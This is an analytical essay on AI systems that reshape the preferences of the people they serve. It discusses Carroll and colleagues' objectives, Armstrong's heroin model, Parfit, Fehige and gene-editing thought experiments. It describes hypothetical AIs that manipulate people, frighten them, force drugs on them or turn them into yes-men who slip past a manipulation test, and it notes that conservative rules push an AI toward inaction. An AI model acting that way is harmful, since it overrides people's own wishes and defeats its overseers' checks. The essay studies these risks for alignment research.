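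In most of the paper's examples, however, the AI does nothing. The original Bob objects to every video, so any plan that includes one fails, no matter how much he would enjoy them once he became a believer. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so her trainer may not nudge her. Derek's assistant has to leave him alone because the unhappy poet he could become would object.

A more capable AI may have even less freedom, because Θ includes every version of a person that the AI *could* produce, even if it never would. Suppose a tutor could bully a pupil into hating mathematics so much that she would prefer no lessons at all. Θ then includes that version of her, and her veto rules out even kind and effective lessons. A less capable tutor that couldn't bully her wouldn't face that veto.

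Adding a wiser version of the person doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could include ideal selves that the person will never become, but each added self is one more that has to agree. Removing the bullied pupil would help, but only if the designer could explain why her opinion doesn't count. The obvious explanation is that the tutor would have produced that opinion illegitimately, but requiring unanimity was meant to avoid deciding which changes are legitimate.

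The rule also favors inaction, which needs no one's approval. Bob the believer scores five steps without videos at −500, but his objection can't make the AI act. Doing nothing may be a terrible default for someone with severe depression, yet a single reachable version of that person who preferred it could block treatment. Kanwal and Tran object that protecting every version makes alignment trivial, because the AI will usually recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They say that if it permits no action, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

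The influence that ParetoUD allows isn't always benign. Carroll and colleagues find that it permits the AI to frighten Charlie into drinking more water, although they are unsure whether this is acceptable. Charlie's score has two parts, one for his disappointment at missing his target and one for his anxiety. The anxious Charlie is much less happy, but he too would rather drink two units than one. His anxiety lowers his score for both plans equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

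| Change | Earlier self, before | Later self, after | At every step | Every reachable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob becomes a believer | Rejects | Approves | Fails | Fails |
| Derek becomes a poet | Approves | Rejects | Passes, then fails | Fails |
| A hundred one-unit moves | Rejects | Approves | Passes | Fails |
| Taylor becomes a cook | Approves | Approves | Passes | Passes |
| The AI frightens Charlie | Approves | Approves | Passes | Passes |

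The AI can frighten Charlie and still pass all four tests, because each version of him judges only how much he drinks, not what the AI did to his mind. Similarly, if the AI used an invented story about teachers' pay to talk Taylor into cooking, every version of Taylor might still prefer cooking to being stuck.

### Wishes about one's own wishes

People have preferences about their own preferences, called *meta-preferences*. Someone who craves cigarettes may wish they didn't, and a parent may hope never to become bitter. Carroll and colleagues name the lack of meta-preferences as a limitation of their model, in which people score actions and states of the world but can't directly score a change from one reward function to another.

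Adding the next cognitive state to what a person scores would correct this:

R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1})

Suppose that tired Diana still scores a nudge at −100 but adds 150 for any step that leaves her energized. She now scores a step with a nudge at 50 and a step without one at 10. Energized Diana already wanted the nudges, so if she also likes being energized, every version of Diana agrees and ParetoUD lets the trainer nudge her. If the original Bob subtracts 150 for becoming a believer, his score for the first video falls from −100 to −250. The two cases were mathematically identical until we included Diana's and Bob's wishes about who they become.

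Charlie could likewise object to being frightened. If he minded that more than drinking too little, the AI would have to leave him alone or find a gentler way to persuade him.

Meta-preferences can change too. The videos might make Bob proud of seeing through official stories, so that he wants to keep wanting the videos. If the AI follows whatever meta-preferences he has at the time, it has a reason to change those as well. The designer could add a third level, what Bob wants his meta-preferences to be, but the AI could change that too. Giving the original Bob a veto protects him, but it again lets an earlier self block later ones.

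People may also be torn about which of their own wishes should govern. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Someone who works long hours to support a family may find that the job keeps them away from that family. Their commitment to the family should probably override the practical goal. But if a strict ideal makes someone miserable, their short-term wants may deserve more weight.

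Novikov (2022), in *Humanity as an entity*, proposes letting people's values settle such conflicts. This is an alternative to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Novikov criticizes for building in the decision to extrapolate people's wishes and make them coherent. The AI would have a model of human values, and whenever it found a contradiction, it would use the model to work out how people would want it resolved. It would extrapolate a person's values only because the person wanted that, and stop once they no longer did. Novikov expects people to reach this point after the worst suffering has ended, when they might prefer to learn at their own pace.

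The proposal addresses people who change themselves to steer the AI. For example, a group might alter its members to care intensely about a single issue, which would give the group more influence over an AI that simply added up current preferences. Novikov's AI would first use its model to check whether people want such alterations to count, and presumably they do not. Novikov gives other examples, including a "mind virus" that rapidly changes most people's values, and says the AI should respond only to genuine changes, in whatever sense people give that word.

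This works if the alteration changes what people want but not how they think conflicts should be settled. A thorough mind virus would change both. If most people in the AI's model were already infected, they might well answer that the virus's values are genuine and should count. The AI would then have to either consult people as they were before the infection, which requires a fixed starting point, or identify who is infected, which requires a separate account of legitimate change.

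A commenter doubts that the model would be any better at judging itself than at answering the original question. Novikov replies that an AI unable to revise its method of combining values would keep its designers' first guess forever. That is a good reason to permit revision, but it doesn't show that the revisions will be good. Novikov accepts that the AI needs a "seed" algorithm for settling conflicts, since otherwise it would never produce an answer. If half of humanity wants disputes settled by majority vote and the other half wants them settled by tradition, the seed determines which method the AI uses.

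### What constructive alignment would measure

At a workshop in January 2026, Kanwal and Tran presented a proposal that turns several of these ideas into limits on an AI's behavior. They call it *constructive alignment*, because people construct their preferences partly through interaction with their surroundings. The AI tries to increase what it estimates to be a person's wellbeing, but it may only use policies that meet five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran also call meta-preferences.

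Here τ is the whole course of events, T is its last moment, and Δ_t is the distance at time t between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under a reference policy.

| Constraint | What the designer would measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's layers of preference, with later conflict discounted by γ | Σ_t γ^t D_coh(t) ≤ ε_coh |
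| Reflective endorsement | How dissatisfied the person at the end is with what happened | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | Distance from the reference preferences | Σ_t Δ_t ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every t |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences | Expected error never increases |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much control the person keeps over their future | No formula given |

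The model represents beliefs separately from preferences, which helps distinguish teaching from deception. An assistant that told Alice burgers were harmless would violate the epistemic integrity constraint. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that students' mistaken ideas about education shaped what they wanted from it, and that correcting those ideas changed their preferences. An AI tutor could make such corrections without violating the constraint. It allows only factual corrections, though, so the AI may not treat a moral disagreement as a mistake to fix.

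Elsa's case is a harder test. Suppose an AI ran the cult's program without telling any lies. Epistemic integrity doesn't rule this out, and neither does reflective endorsement, since the AI asks Elsa at the end, when she already approves. If the program worked well, her wants, goals and identity might all agree on jazz, so she could score higher for inner coherence than someone with ordinary doubts.

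That leaves the limit on influence, but a limit strict enough to stop the cult could also stop the music lessons. Daniel started out as bored by jazz as Elsa and came to love it as much, so if an AI had guided him too, it would have moved him about as far. Speed might distinguish the two cases, and Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit speed. But their formula limits the distance from the reference preferences at each moment, so it would permit a sudden jump to just under the limit. To limit speed, it would have to compare the distances at successive moments.

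The formula can also miss large changes because it compares averages. Suppose preferences lie on a scale, and the AI is equally likely to move a person 10 units up or 10 units down. The expected change is zero, so Δ_t is zero and the AI has used none of its allowance. Comparing the full range of likely preferences would fix this, but a modest change that lasts for years would still count against the allowance at every step, even if the person is grateful for it throughout.

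Kanwal and Tran present the formulas as a sketch. They leave open how to measure each quantity, where to set the limits and which reference policy to use, and say these choices involve moral commitments as well as facts. They also accept that not intervening is a poor reference policy when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. In such cases, the AI may have to intervene to preserve the person's ability to choose.

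Empowerment is the constraint most likely to distinguish Daniel's case from Elsa's. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts and taken up something else, while the cult steadily reduced what Elsa was able to do or even consider. The constraint is close to Ammann's requirement that people be able to change course. But it is the only constraint without a formula, and Kanwal and Tran give it the most weight when the AI is unsure what the person wants. After the cult had changed Elsa, an AI could be very sure that she wanted jazz, so it would give the constraint less weight in her case.

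## Whether satisfaction can be compared before and after a change

An AI that serves whatever preferences people hold at the time converts Bob because he rates a step 100 once he believes, and only 10 before. This difference is a reason to convert him only if both ratings are on the same scale, as two people's heights are. If they aren't, "easier to satisfy" has no definite meaning, and nobody can say whether the AI has an incentive to change him.

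People's choices don't provide a shared scale for comparing their satisfaction before and after a change. Suppose researchers observe all of someone's choices, including choices between gambles, and find a reward function R that explains them. Then a·R + b explains them equally well, for any positive number a and any number b. This is harmless while the person stays the same, because b shifts every option equally. But once the AI can change the person, a b added to the changed person's rewards affects only the futures in which the change has happened. Subtracting 90 from all of Bob the believer's scores would alter none of his choices, but the AI would no longer gain by converting him, however long the horizon.

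Economists face the same problem when they compare different people. Some try to solve it with *extended preferences*, which rank combinations of a life and the tastes of the person living it, such as Ann's life with Ann's tastes against Ben's life with Ben's. John Broome argues, in an essay in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998), that this fails, and that anyone who thinks preferences only rank options must give up comparing how well off different people are. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, defends a version of the idea but accepts that welfare economics has no agreed solution. Comparing one person before and after a change may be easier than comparing two strangers, since both selves share a past. But if the designer asks the person to rank the two lives, the answer may depend on which self replies, and the AI can influence the later one.

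### The heroin model

To avoid the problem, some designs have the AI treat a person's preferences as a fact about the past, which it can discover but not change. In Stuart Armstrong's *Heroin model*, a small worked example, such an AI still forces an addictive drug on someone.

The AI's only decision is whether to force heroin on a person. The person then takes one of five actions, ranging from strongly seeking out heroin to strongly avoiding it. These actions matter very little in themselves, but they reveal what the person wants. The person will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on them, and will make moderate efforts to avoid it otherwise.

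The AI considers 25 utility functions that the person might have. Five are simple, such as U(−), a mild wish to avoid heroin, or U(++), a strong wish for it. The other 20 are compound. For example, U(++,−) belongs to someone who strongly wants heroin if the AI has forced it on them, and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. The AI assumes the person is rational, meaning they always act in line with their utility function.

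At first the AI knows little about people except that they tend to think heroin is bad. It gives a probability of 0.45 to a mild wish to avoid the drug and 0.45 to a strong one. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to people who strongly want heroin, forcing it would have an expected score of only

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

and not forcing it would score at least 1.15. The AI leaves the person alone.

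Now suppose that before deciding, the AI learns exactly how people behave. Only one utility function, U(++,−), would lead a rational person to seek heroin desperately after a forced dose and avoid it moderately otherwise. By this function, forcing heroin scores 2 and not forcing it scores 1, so the AI forces it.

The AI's model never includes a change in anyone's preferences. In the model, the person has always had one complicated preference, and injecting them with heroin satisfies the better half of it. To an outsider, the AI has replaced a wish to avoid heroin with a craving for it. Treating preferences as a fixed fact doesn't prevent this, because the AI can include the effects of its own interference in what it treats as fixed.

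Armstrong's diagnosis is that the AI has the wrong account of how wants lead to actions. In reality, forced heroin makes people seek more of it whatever they wanted before:

P′(a₊₊ | F, U) = 1 for every U

Here F is the decision to force the drug and a₊₊ is desperate seeking. An AI that knew this would learn nothing about people's wants from their cravings. Its only useful evidence would be that people left alone moderately avoid heroin. With the same starting probabilities, that evidence makes the simple wish to avoid heroin at least 82 percent likely. Forcing the drug then scores at most −0.45, and not forcing it scores 1.

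However, the AI can't find this correction by watching people. Any behavior is consistent with a rational person whose wants are complicated enough, so the wrong account's predictions are always correct. This is why the AI does worse the more it learns. Armstrong says "you can't derive a wants from a did," comparing this to the philosophical point that facts alone don't settle what people ought to do.

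Several commenters on the post doubted that irrationality was the problem. One pointed out that it is sensible to avoid heroin unless you are already addicted, and that the drug in effect replaces the person with someone else. By that reasoning, the AI might do even better by replacing the person with a rock. Another commenter imagined a drug that does nothing except cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. Nobody benefits from the first dose, but anyone who has taken it has good reason to want a second, so wanting the second is no evidence that the first did them any good.

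A third comment replaced the heroin with a sock. Someone who receives a single sock will go looking for another, and few people would object to the gift. The two cases can have the same formal structure, so an AI that sees only the behavior can't tell whether it has overwritten a preference or started to meet one.

### A constant that behavior cannot reveal

A more technical critic in the same discussion denied that the model shows an AI making people easier to satisfy. The person's compound utility function can be written as "if the AI gives heroin, then U₁, otherwise U₂". Subtracting 1,000 from the first part gives "if the AI gives heroin, then U₁ − 1000, otherwise U₂". Both functions predict the same behavior, because the person never decides whether the AI gives the drug. But with Armstrong's numbers, forcing heroin now scores −998 instead of 2, so the AI leaves the person alone. Its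 decision therefore depends on its starting assumptions about which function the person has.

The critic then considered a case in which behavior would be informative. Suppose giving heroin also causes some event X, and the person can influence X. Someone who is better off by their own standards when X happens will try to bring it about, and someone who loses 1,000 by it will try to prevent it. If the person does neither, the AI can conclude that they are about equally well off with or without X. It should then adjust the two parts of the function until their values are equal, which leaves it no reason to cause X.

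Armstrong agreed that utility functions need a common scale before anyone compares them, and suggested that a method for putting them on one might also work between the two parts of a compound function. He maintained that, given such a scale, the AI picks the part that is easier to satisfy. He explained that the AI in his initial model estimates the size of a reward from how hard people work for it, so it counts desperate seeking of heroin as evidence that heroin is very rewarding.

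The critic asked why an addict's willingness to crawl over broken glass for heroin shouldn't count instead as evidence that going without it is very bad. Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. That willingness shows that having a dose is much better for the addict than not having one, but it doesn't show how either compares with never having been an addict.

They also disagreed about whether addiction makes someone easier to satisfy. Armstrong thought that a person is clearly easier to satisfy once a single desire for heroin replaces their hopes for art and meaning. The critic replied that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, which would make them harder to satisfy, although an AI that took effort as a sign of reward might still create them. For the critic, making people easier to satisfy means something like making them want the speed of light to exceed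 100 meters per second, which it already does, and the model contains no argument that an AI would do that.

Armstrong answered that heroin is only a first step. Once the person is addicted, the AI could ask, "is your true reward function r?" and offer a dose for saying yes. An AI that assumes people are rational, and treats the dose as a short-term matter, could believe the answer and so conclude that the person has whatever reward function it picks. The critic predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail for the same reason as before. The prediction looks right about one step, because the AI has to decide which r to ask about by comparing how high it could score on each candidate, and a hidden constant in any of them could change the result.

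Armstrong showed that an AI can replace someone's preferences even when those preferences are fixed in its own model. The critic showed that the model doesn't determine whether it will. This offers little reassurance because a working AI needs some starting assumptions, and these will include a constant whether or not anyone chose it. The AI in the model prefers simple explanations, so it would probably favor a function without an extra 1,000, but simplicity is no evidence about whether forced heroin is good for people.

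The missing constant matters only to some of the rules for choosing whose preferences count. The real-time and final-reward objectives need it because the AI's actions determine which self does the scoring. If the AI uses only the preferences people had at the start, every plan gets the same constant, so it cancels out when plans are compared. The natural-shifts objective uses different selves at different times, but the AI can't influence which ones, so their constants also cancel out. Requiring every reachable version of a person to agree avoids the problem too, because it never compares one version's scores with another's.

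A designer could keep the real-time objective and choose a scale, for instance by giving every self the same score for the best life the AI could provide for them. Taking 90 off the believer's scores does this for Bob, and in general such a scale stops the AI from raising its long-run score by swapping one self for another. But it would also raise the scores of the frightened Charlie, who worries about dehydration, to the level of the calm one. That would remove the AI's only reason not to frighten him, which was that he would be less satisfied afterwards.

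### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong later tried to turn the arbitrariness of the scale into a way of catching manipulation. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, he describes a typical faulty version of the goal "satisfy human preferences":

R = Σ_{u∈U} A_u · u

U is a set of utility functions a person might have, and for each u in U, A_u is 1 if the person agrees to maximize u and 0 if they don't. An AI that can change what people agree to will look for the u it can make highest, then turn the person into a fanatic for it.

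Suppose the AI could reach a score of 5 for someone devoted to painting and 8 for someone devoted to collecting stamps. It will create a stamp collector. If the designer had doubled all the painting scores, the AI could reach 10 with a painter and would create a painter instead. For an AI that can't change people and knows what they want, the doubling makes no difference, since a painter gets the same paints and canvases either way. (If it has to act while still unsure what they want, doubling can affect how it hedges, but adding a constant can't.)

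A designer can test whether an AI is choosing a person's values for them by making several versions of its goal that differ only in how they scale or shift the candidate utilities, and predicting what the person would end up wanting under each. If the predictions differ between versions, the AI is probably choosing the values. If it were learning them, the results would be much the same every time, because they would depend on facts about the person.

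The designer has to test a wide range of scales. Doubling the painting scores is enough to expose an AI choosing between 5 and 8, but if the stamp collector were worth 8,000, the designer would have to multiply them by more than 1,600 before the AI switched.

Armstrong himself found a worse problem. The AI could turn the person into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is useful to the AI on almost any scale, because the AI can then propose whichever goal scores highest. The test would find the same alteration under every version of the goal, so it would not flag a problem. A designer could also check what the AI would then suggest to the yes-man, which should still vary with the scale. But Armstrong's post ends with the problem unresolved, and for this extended test the designer would need to predict the AI's plans well past the point where the person could no longer disagree.

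### Counting wants

A designer could count satisfied wants instead of measuring how strongly people feel, since whether someone has what they want is often a plain fact. But this wouldn't settle the comparison, because there are several ways to count, and they give an AI incentives to change people in different ways.

Suppose a person has ten wants, six of which are met. The AI could leave the person alone or help with two more wants. It could also change the person, either by removing every want except one that is already met or by adding a thousand that are easy to meet, such as wanting the sun to rise, and meeting them all.

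| What the AI does | Wants met | Share met | Wants unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 6 | 60% | 4 |
| Helps with two more wants | 8 | 80% | 2 |
| Cuts the person down to one met want | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Adds a thousand cheap wants and meets them | 1,006 | 99.6% | 4 |

An AI that maximizes the number of wants met will add easily met wants, but it will never reduce the person's existing wants, because that loses five met wants. An AI that minimizes unmet wants will reduce the person's existing wants, but it gains nothing by adding easily met ones. An AI that maximizes the share of wants met scores higher by making either change than by honestly helping. So whichever of these measures the designer picks, some way of changing the person scores higher than helping them.

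The number of wants also depends on how we describe them. Someone who wants a happy family has one want, or three if we count a happy wife, a happy son and a happy daughter separately. Most people would say that a wish about one's family should outweigh a wish about the sunrise however we count them, which means weighting wants by their strength.

### Parfit's addictive drug

An AI that weights wants by strength is still rewarded for adding new ones, as long as they are strong. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines a stranger who injects someone with an addictive drug. The person then wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if an hour passes without a dose. The stranger provides an ample supply, so this never happens. The injections aren't pleasant either, and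 the rest of each day goes on as before.

Parfit uses this case to argue against what he calls *summative* theories, which measure a person's good by adding a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative one for each unfulfilled desire, according to its strength. Suppose the victim's unfulfilled wish not to be an addict counts for −2 each day, and their fulfilled desire for the morning's injection counts for 10. The drug then improves the victim's life by 8 a day, although they never wanted to be addicted and always regret it. Parfit finds this implausible, because having a strong desire and fulfilling it every day, with no pleasure in either, doesn't seem to benefit anyone.

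One repair would be to ignore any desire that people would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because the repaired theory couldn't count agony as bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony intensely wants it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire.

Parfit prefers *global* theories, which consider only what people want for their life as a whole, or for some substantial part of it. The addict's morning desires no longer count separately, because the addict has already taken them into account in preferring a life without addiction. Parfit also imagines choosing between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. On a summative theory, the endless life must eventually come out better, since its small daily satisfactions add up without limit. Similarly, an AI with a long horizon can add up enough small satisfactions after changing a person to outweigh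 that person's objection to the change. A global theory prevents both results.

The drug case is easy for a global theory, though, because the victim objects before and after. A more thorough drug would also make its victims glad to be addicts. Parfit discusses a milder conflict of this kind, in which he could go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear* and wouldn't regret either choice. He concludes that staying in gives him the better evening if he would be very glad to have stayed in but only mildly glad to have gone to the party.

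Choosing whichever option you would be more glad of is sensible advice when deciding between *King Lear* and a party, because nobody is tampering with how glad you will be. An optimizer given the same goal would be rewarded for making people intensely glad of whatever had happened to them. The goal would also require comparing how strongly two different selves feel, and Parfit says that such calculations work only if the strengths of desires can be compared.

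The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a case where the two selves differ much more. A happy, fulfilled person could take a pill that would raise their lifetime satisfaction but make them abandon their career, goals and loved ones. The essay suggests that if they would rather honor their present attachments, taking the pill could be worse for them, however satisfied it left them. This view protects the person by giving priority to the self who has not yet taken the pill, which is how a fixed target protects Bob.

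### Wants that add nothing when met

Parfit's summative theorist assumes that having a satisfied preference is better than having no preference. Christoph Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) argues instead that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as never having had it. On this view, which Fehige calls *antifrustrationism*, a frustrated preference is bad, and satisfying a preference only avoids that badness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, a short guide to research on the view, quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

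This amounts to choosing a scale on which every satisfied preference scores 0, whoever has it, and frustrated ones score less. It also answers the question Armstrong's critic asked about addicts, because it treats meeting a craving as only avoiding a harm. On this scale, an addict with a dose is no better off than someone who wants to avoid heroin and does. Forcing heroin on someone who wished not to be drugged frustrates that wish, and no number of satisfied cravings can make up for it. Parfit's stranger therefore does only harm, and creating the thousand easily satisfied wants in the table adds no value.

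Under antifrustrationism, an AI still has an incentive to remove wants that are hard to meet. If someone longs to be a concert violinist but has no talent, an AI could remove the longing and leave nothing frustrated. The view also implies that a person who wants nothing is better off than one with a thousand met wants and a single unmet one. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Gustaf Arrhenius and Nils Holtug among the philosophers who have objected to the view.

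Fehige's supporters can reply that the violinist probably wants to keep the longing, so removing it frustrates another preference. But the AI could remove the longing and the wish to keep it at once. That would frustrate nothing if a wish stops counting once the person loses it. If lost wishes still count, though, an adult who gave up a childhood wish to be an astronaut may count as worse off for not becoming one.

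### Wanting whatever happens

None of these ways of scoring would rule out the most complete alteration. Paul Forrester's *The Desire Machine* imagines minor brain surgery that makes people want everything that actually happens. Afterwards they have an enormous number of wants, all of them met, so the operation improves their score in all three columns of the table. It also counts as an improvement under Parfit's summative theories, and antifrustrationism gives no grounds for objecting to the result. Since these people approve of everything, they have no reason to do anything, and they sink into lethargy.

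Forrester explains that if people judge a change in their desires by the desires they already have, almost every change looks like a mistake, including growing up. If they judge it by the desires they will have afterwards, they will approve of whichever desire they acquire. Someone choosing whether to acquire a desire to visit Mars or a desire to do woodworking therefore needs a tiebreaker, and the obvious one is that woodworking is achievable. But if being easy to satisfy counts in a desire's favor, no desire is better than one for something that has already happened.

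One way to resist this conclusion is to allow only changes that make a person's existing desires more coherent. The machine would fail this test because it replaces a person's desires wholesale. Forrester objects that few adults' desires are a coherent extension of what they wanted at five, and that someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. The test also only rules out entering the machine. Life inside would still have the higher level of well-being, so an AI that maximizes well-being would still rank the machine highest.

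Forrester's own answer is that desires can be more or less *fitting*, as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. A satisfied desire adds to well-being in proportion to how worthwhile its object is. The machine would make people want all the injustice in the world, but satisfying those desires would do them little or no good.

This weighting improves the results in the table. If the ten original wants each have a weight of 1 and the easily satisfied ones 0.001, adding a thousand easily satisfied wants brings the total to 7, less than the 8 the AI gets by helping with two more of the originals. But adding a million would bring it to 1,006. Only a weight of exactly zero stops the AI from getting a higher total by adding enough of these wants, and Forrester leaves open whether any desire is completely unfitting.

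The weights also can't come from what the person wants, since the AI could change that. A designer would have to say what is worth wanting, which pointing the AI at people's preferences was supposed to avoid. Forrester also allows the answer to differ between creatures, as it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner. If what is worth wanting depends on what kind of creature someone is, an AI able to alter bodies and brains could also change what is worth wanting for them.

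## Gene editing, brain alteration and uploading as tests of each view

Carroll and colleagues test their rules mainly on ordinary influence, such as videos, nudges and encouragement. An AI that could edit genes, rewire brains or copy minds could also change what people want by those means, which differ from persuasion in ways that matter to every rule.

Physically altering the brain can produce a much wider range of minds than persuasion, which has to work with the brain a person already has. Some drives are hard to change through persuasion. Many religions have tried to restrain the sex drive, but only a few sects fully succeeded, and those almost died out. An AI that understood the brain well enough could alter the drive itself. It might also connect the neurons that represent the Golden Gate Bridge to those that signal reward, making anyone admire the bridge.

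The results can also last longer than those of persuasion. Someone who has been persuaded may later hear a better argument, and their children are born without the belief. But a genetic edit to an embryo usually lasts for life, and later generations can inherit it if it reaches the sperm or egg cells. Persuasion also varies between cultures, so there are usually outsiders who can object, whereas a heritable edit made worldwide would eventually leave none.

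Gene editing may also leave no sign of abuse. To change someone's values a great deal by talking, a manipulator often has to frighten them, lie to them or forbid them to question certain ideas, and an observer can notice the fear and confusion. A child whose genes an AI edited before birth could grow up healthy, calm and well informed, with nothing to show that the AI had chosen what the child would want.

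### Two edits to human nature

Suppose that 2 to 4 percent of people, or 160 to 320 million in a world of eight billion, are psychopaths, who have little empathy or remorse. Suppose also that the cause is mainly genetic, an explanation only some psychologists accept. Finally, suppose that doctors can prevent the condition by editing a newborn's genes while the brain is still developing, but can do little for adults.

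Most people would like psychopathy to disappear, because psychopaths exploit them and make it harder to know whom to trust. But many psychopaths see their lack of conscience as an advantage and want things to stay as they are. They don't want everyone to be like them, since that would leave no trusting people to exploit. An AI that added up everyone's preferences would probably side with the majority and have every affected newborn's genes edited. Within a few generations there would be no psychopaths, without the AI altering any adults.

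A different edit could reduce war. When groups fight, people tend to stop seeing their enemies as fully human, which makes killing easier. In peacetime most people find this appalling. But a country that removed the tendency would be at a disadvantage against one that kept it. A more careful edit would leave people able to dehumanize only those who had clearly done it to others first. If everyone had this version, nobody would start dehumanizing others, barring a serious misunderstanding or a successful disinformation campaign. The thought experiment assumes that this edit also works on adults.

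The views disagree about whose values the AI should count once the edits are complete:

| Rule | After the psychopathy edit | After the war edit |
|---|---|---|
| People as they now are | The edited population | The edited population |
| People as they were at the start | The original mix, including psychopaths | The original people, including any hatred they felt at launch |
| CEV, based on people at launch | What the original mix would want if they knew more | What the original people would want if they knew more |
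| No-AI baseline | The original mix, unless people would have made the edit anyway | The unedited people, unless they would have made the edit anyway |
| Approval before the change | No new values, since newborns can't approve | The new values of adults who agreed |
| Approval after the change | The edited population, if they are glad of it | The edited population, if they are glad of it |
| Changes people direct themselves | No new values, since newborns direct nothing | The new values of adults who chose freely |
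| Every reachable version | Psychopathic versions too, which could veto the edit | Wartime versions too, which could veto the edit |

Under the first rule, the AI has its usual reason to make both edits, because a population without the conflict is easier to satisfy. Many people would welcome the result. But the AI has the same reason to edit out any minority whose wishes are inconvenient, such as people who insist on privacy.

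Fixing the target at the start doesn't prevent the psychopathy edit either, since the original majority wanted it. The only difference is that the AI keeps weighing the psychopaths' wishes after the last of them has died. In the war case, the outcome depends heavily on when the AI is launched. If the designers recorded people's preferences during a war, the target could include a wish to see the enemy suffer, and the AI would still serve that wish when nobody felt it anymore.

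The no-AI baseline gives the strangest result for individuals. If gene editing with an AI's help keeps a girl from growing up to be a psychopath, the natural-shifts objective still has the AI score her life by what that psychopath would have wanted. Even if she is honest and affectionate, the AI would keep looking for people she could exploit. The problem disappears if her parents would have chosen the edit without the AI's help, which is possible because gene editing already exists.

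CEV is harder to predict. Most people probably wish they were less ready to hate, so their extrapolated wishes would favor the war edit. Psychopaths who knew more might still not want a conscience, and Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't specify exactly how much disagreement should keep the AI from acting.

### Counting only values that could have evolved

*Evolved-values learning* is a tentative proposal for letting human values develop without leaving them open to unlimited engineering. The AI would follow people's current values, except those that resulted from damage, such as addiction, trauma or deliberate deception. It would also discount values that came from altered genes, unless the altered gene pool could have evolved among people with only Stone Age technology in some natural niche, not necessarily the African savanna. Where people's current values left a choice open, the AI would favor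 what humans evolved to like, such as gardens and happy children.

The reasoning is that evolved values reflect what a species needed to survive, while an engineer could have given people any values. Tying the test to survival also allows more change than tying it to the exact genes people had when the AI was launched.

Excluding damage handles some earlier cases well. The AI would ignore a craving for heroin that it had created by forcing the drug on someone, and the love of jazz that Elsa's cult produced with drugs and pressure. But someone has to decide what counts as damage. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, and an AI that had relied on their manual would have discounted the wishes of millions of healthy people. A designer who classed psychopathy as damage could ignore psychopaths' wishes before any edit took place. The proposal instead treats psychopathy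 as a normal human variation, so how the AI treats it depends on the evolutionary test.

That test uses the idea of a stable mix of behaviors, meaning one in which no rare alternative would do better and spread. A simple model shows how a small minority of exploiters can be part of such a mix. Animals compete in pairs for food worth V. "Hawks" fight for it, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. "Doves" share with each other and give way to hawks. If p is the proportion of hawks, the two types do equally well when

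p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

The left side is a hawk's average gain and the right side is a dove's. Solving the equation gives p = V/C, so if the food is worth 3 and an injury subtracts 100, hawks settle at 3 percent of the population. If someone removes all the hawks, each dove gains 1.5 per meeting, but the first new hawk gains 3, so hawks will return.

If psychopathy survives for a similar reason, a population without it wouldn't be stable in the wild. The psychopathy edit would then fail the test, and the AI would have to keep counting the 2 to 4 percent of people who would have been psychopaths, giving weight to wishes that no living person has. The war edit passes because its designers made sure edited groups could hold their own against unedited ones.

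The psychopathy edit could pass too, if the designers also made everyone else so good at spotting and shunning psychopaths that the condition couldn't return. But the weight of psychopaths' wishes would then depend on how easily other people could defeat them, which seems to have little to do with whether the wishes deserve to count. A gene that made people crueler or gentler to strangers would likewise pass or fail depending on whether it helped their tribe win or led to its defeat.

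The test protects people against some extreme alterations. People who wanted whatever happened would soon starve on the savanna, so an AI couldn't make its task trivial by engineering them. Any population that passed would still want food, safety and company. But the AI would still have a reason to create whichever passing population was easiest to please. The test also gives little protection against persuasion that causes no damage.

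Implants that change what people value fail automatically. They would be useless after a collapse of civilization, and an engineer could design them to produce any desire, including a desire for nothing but paperclips. Yet if a gene edit and an implant made two people equally patient, the AI might count the first person's new patience but would have to ignore the second's. A woman who wants to see her friends again after an implant relieves her severe depression has a better case for having that desire counted, because the AI could treat depression as damage and count what she would want without it.

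A later essay, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. It acknowledges that some of these suit modern life badly. For example, people evolved to love sugar and fat, and now get diabetes and heart disease. An AI could serve the craving, serve the preferences that better-adapted people would have, or invent better appetite drugs. To choose between these, the essay uses something like CEV, asking what people would want if they knew more and "also were more evolved". It suggests carrying this extrapolation only part of the way.

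A commenter objects that humans also evolved ambition for power and loyalty to their own tribe. The reply is that the AI should rely on moral intuitions that the great majority share. Those intuitions would rule out killing everyone but leave many contested choices open, as the essay acknowledges.

### A faithful copy

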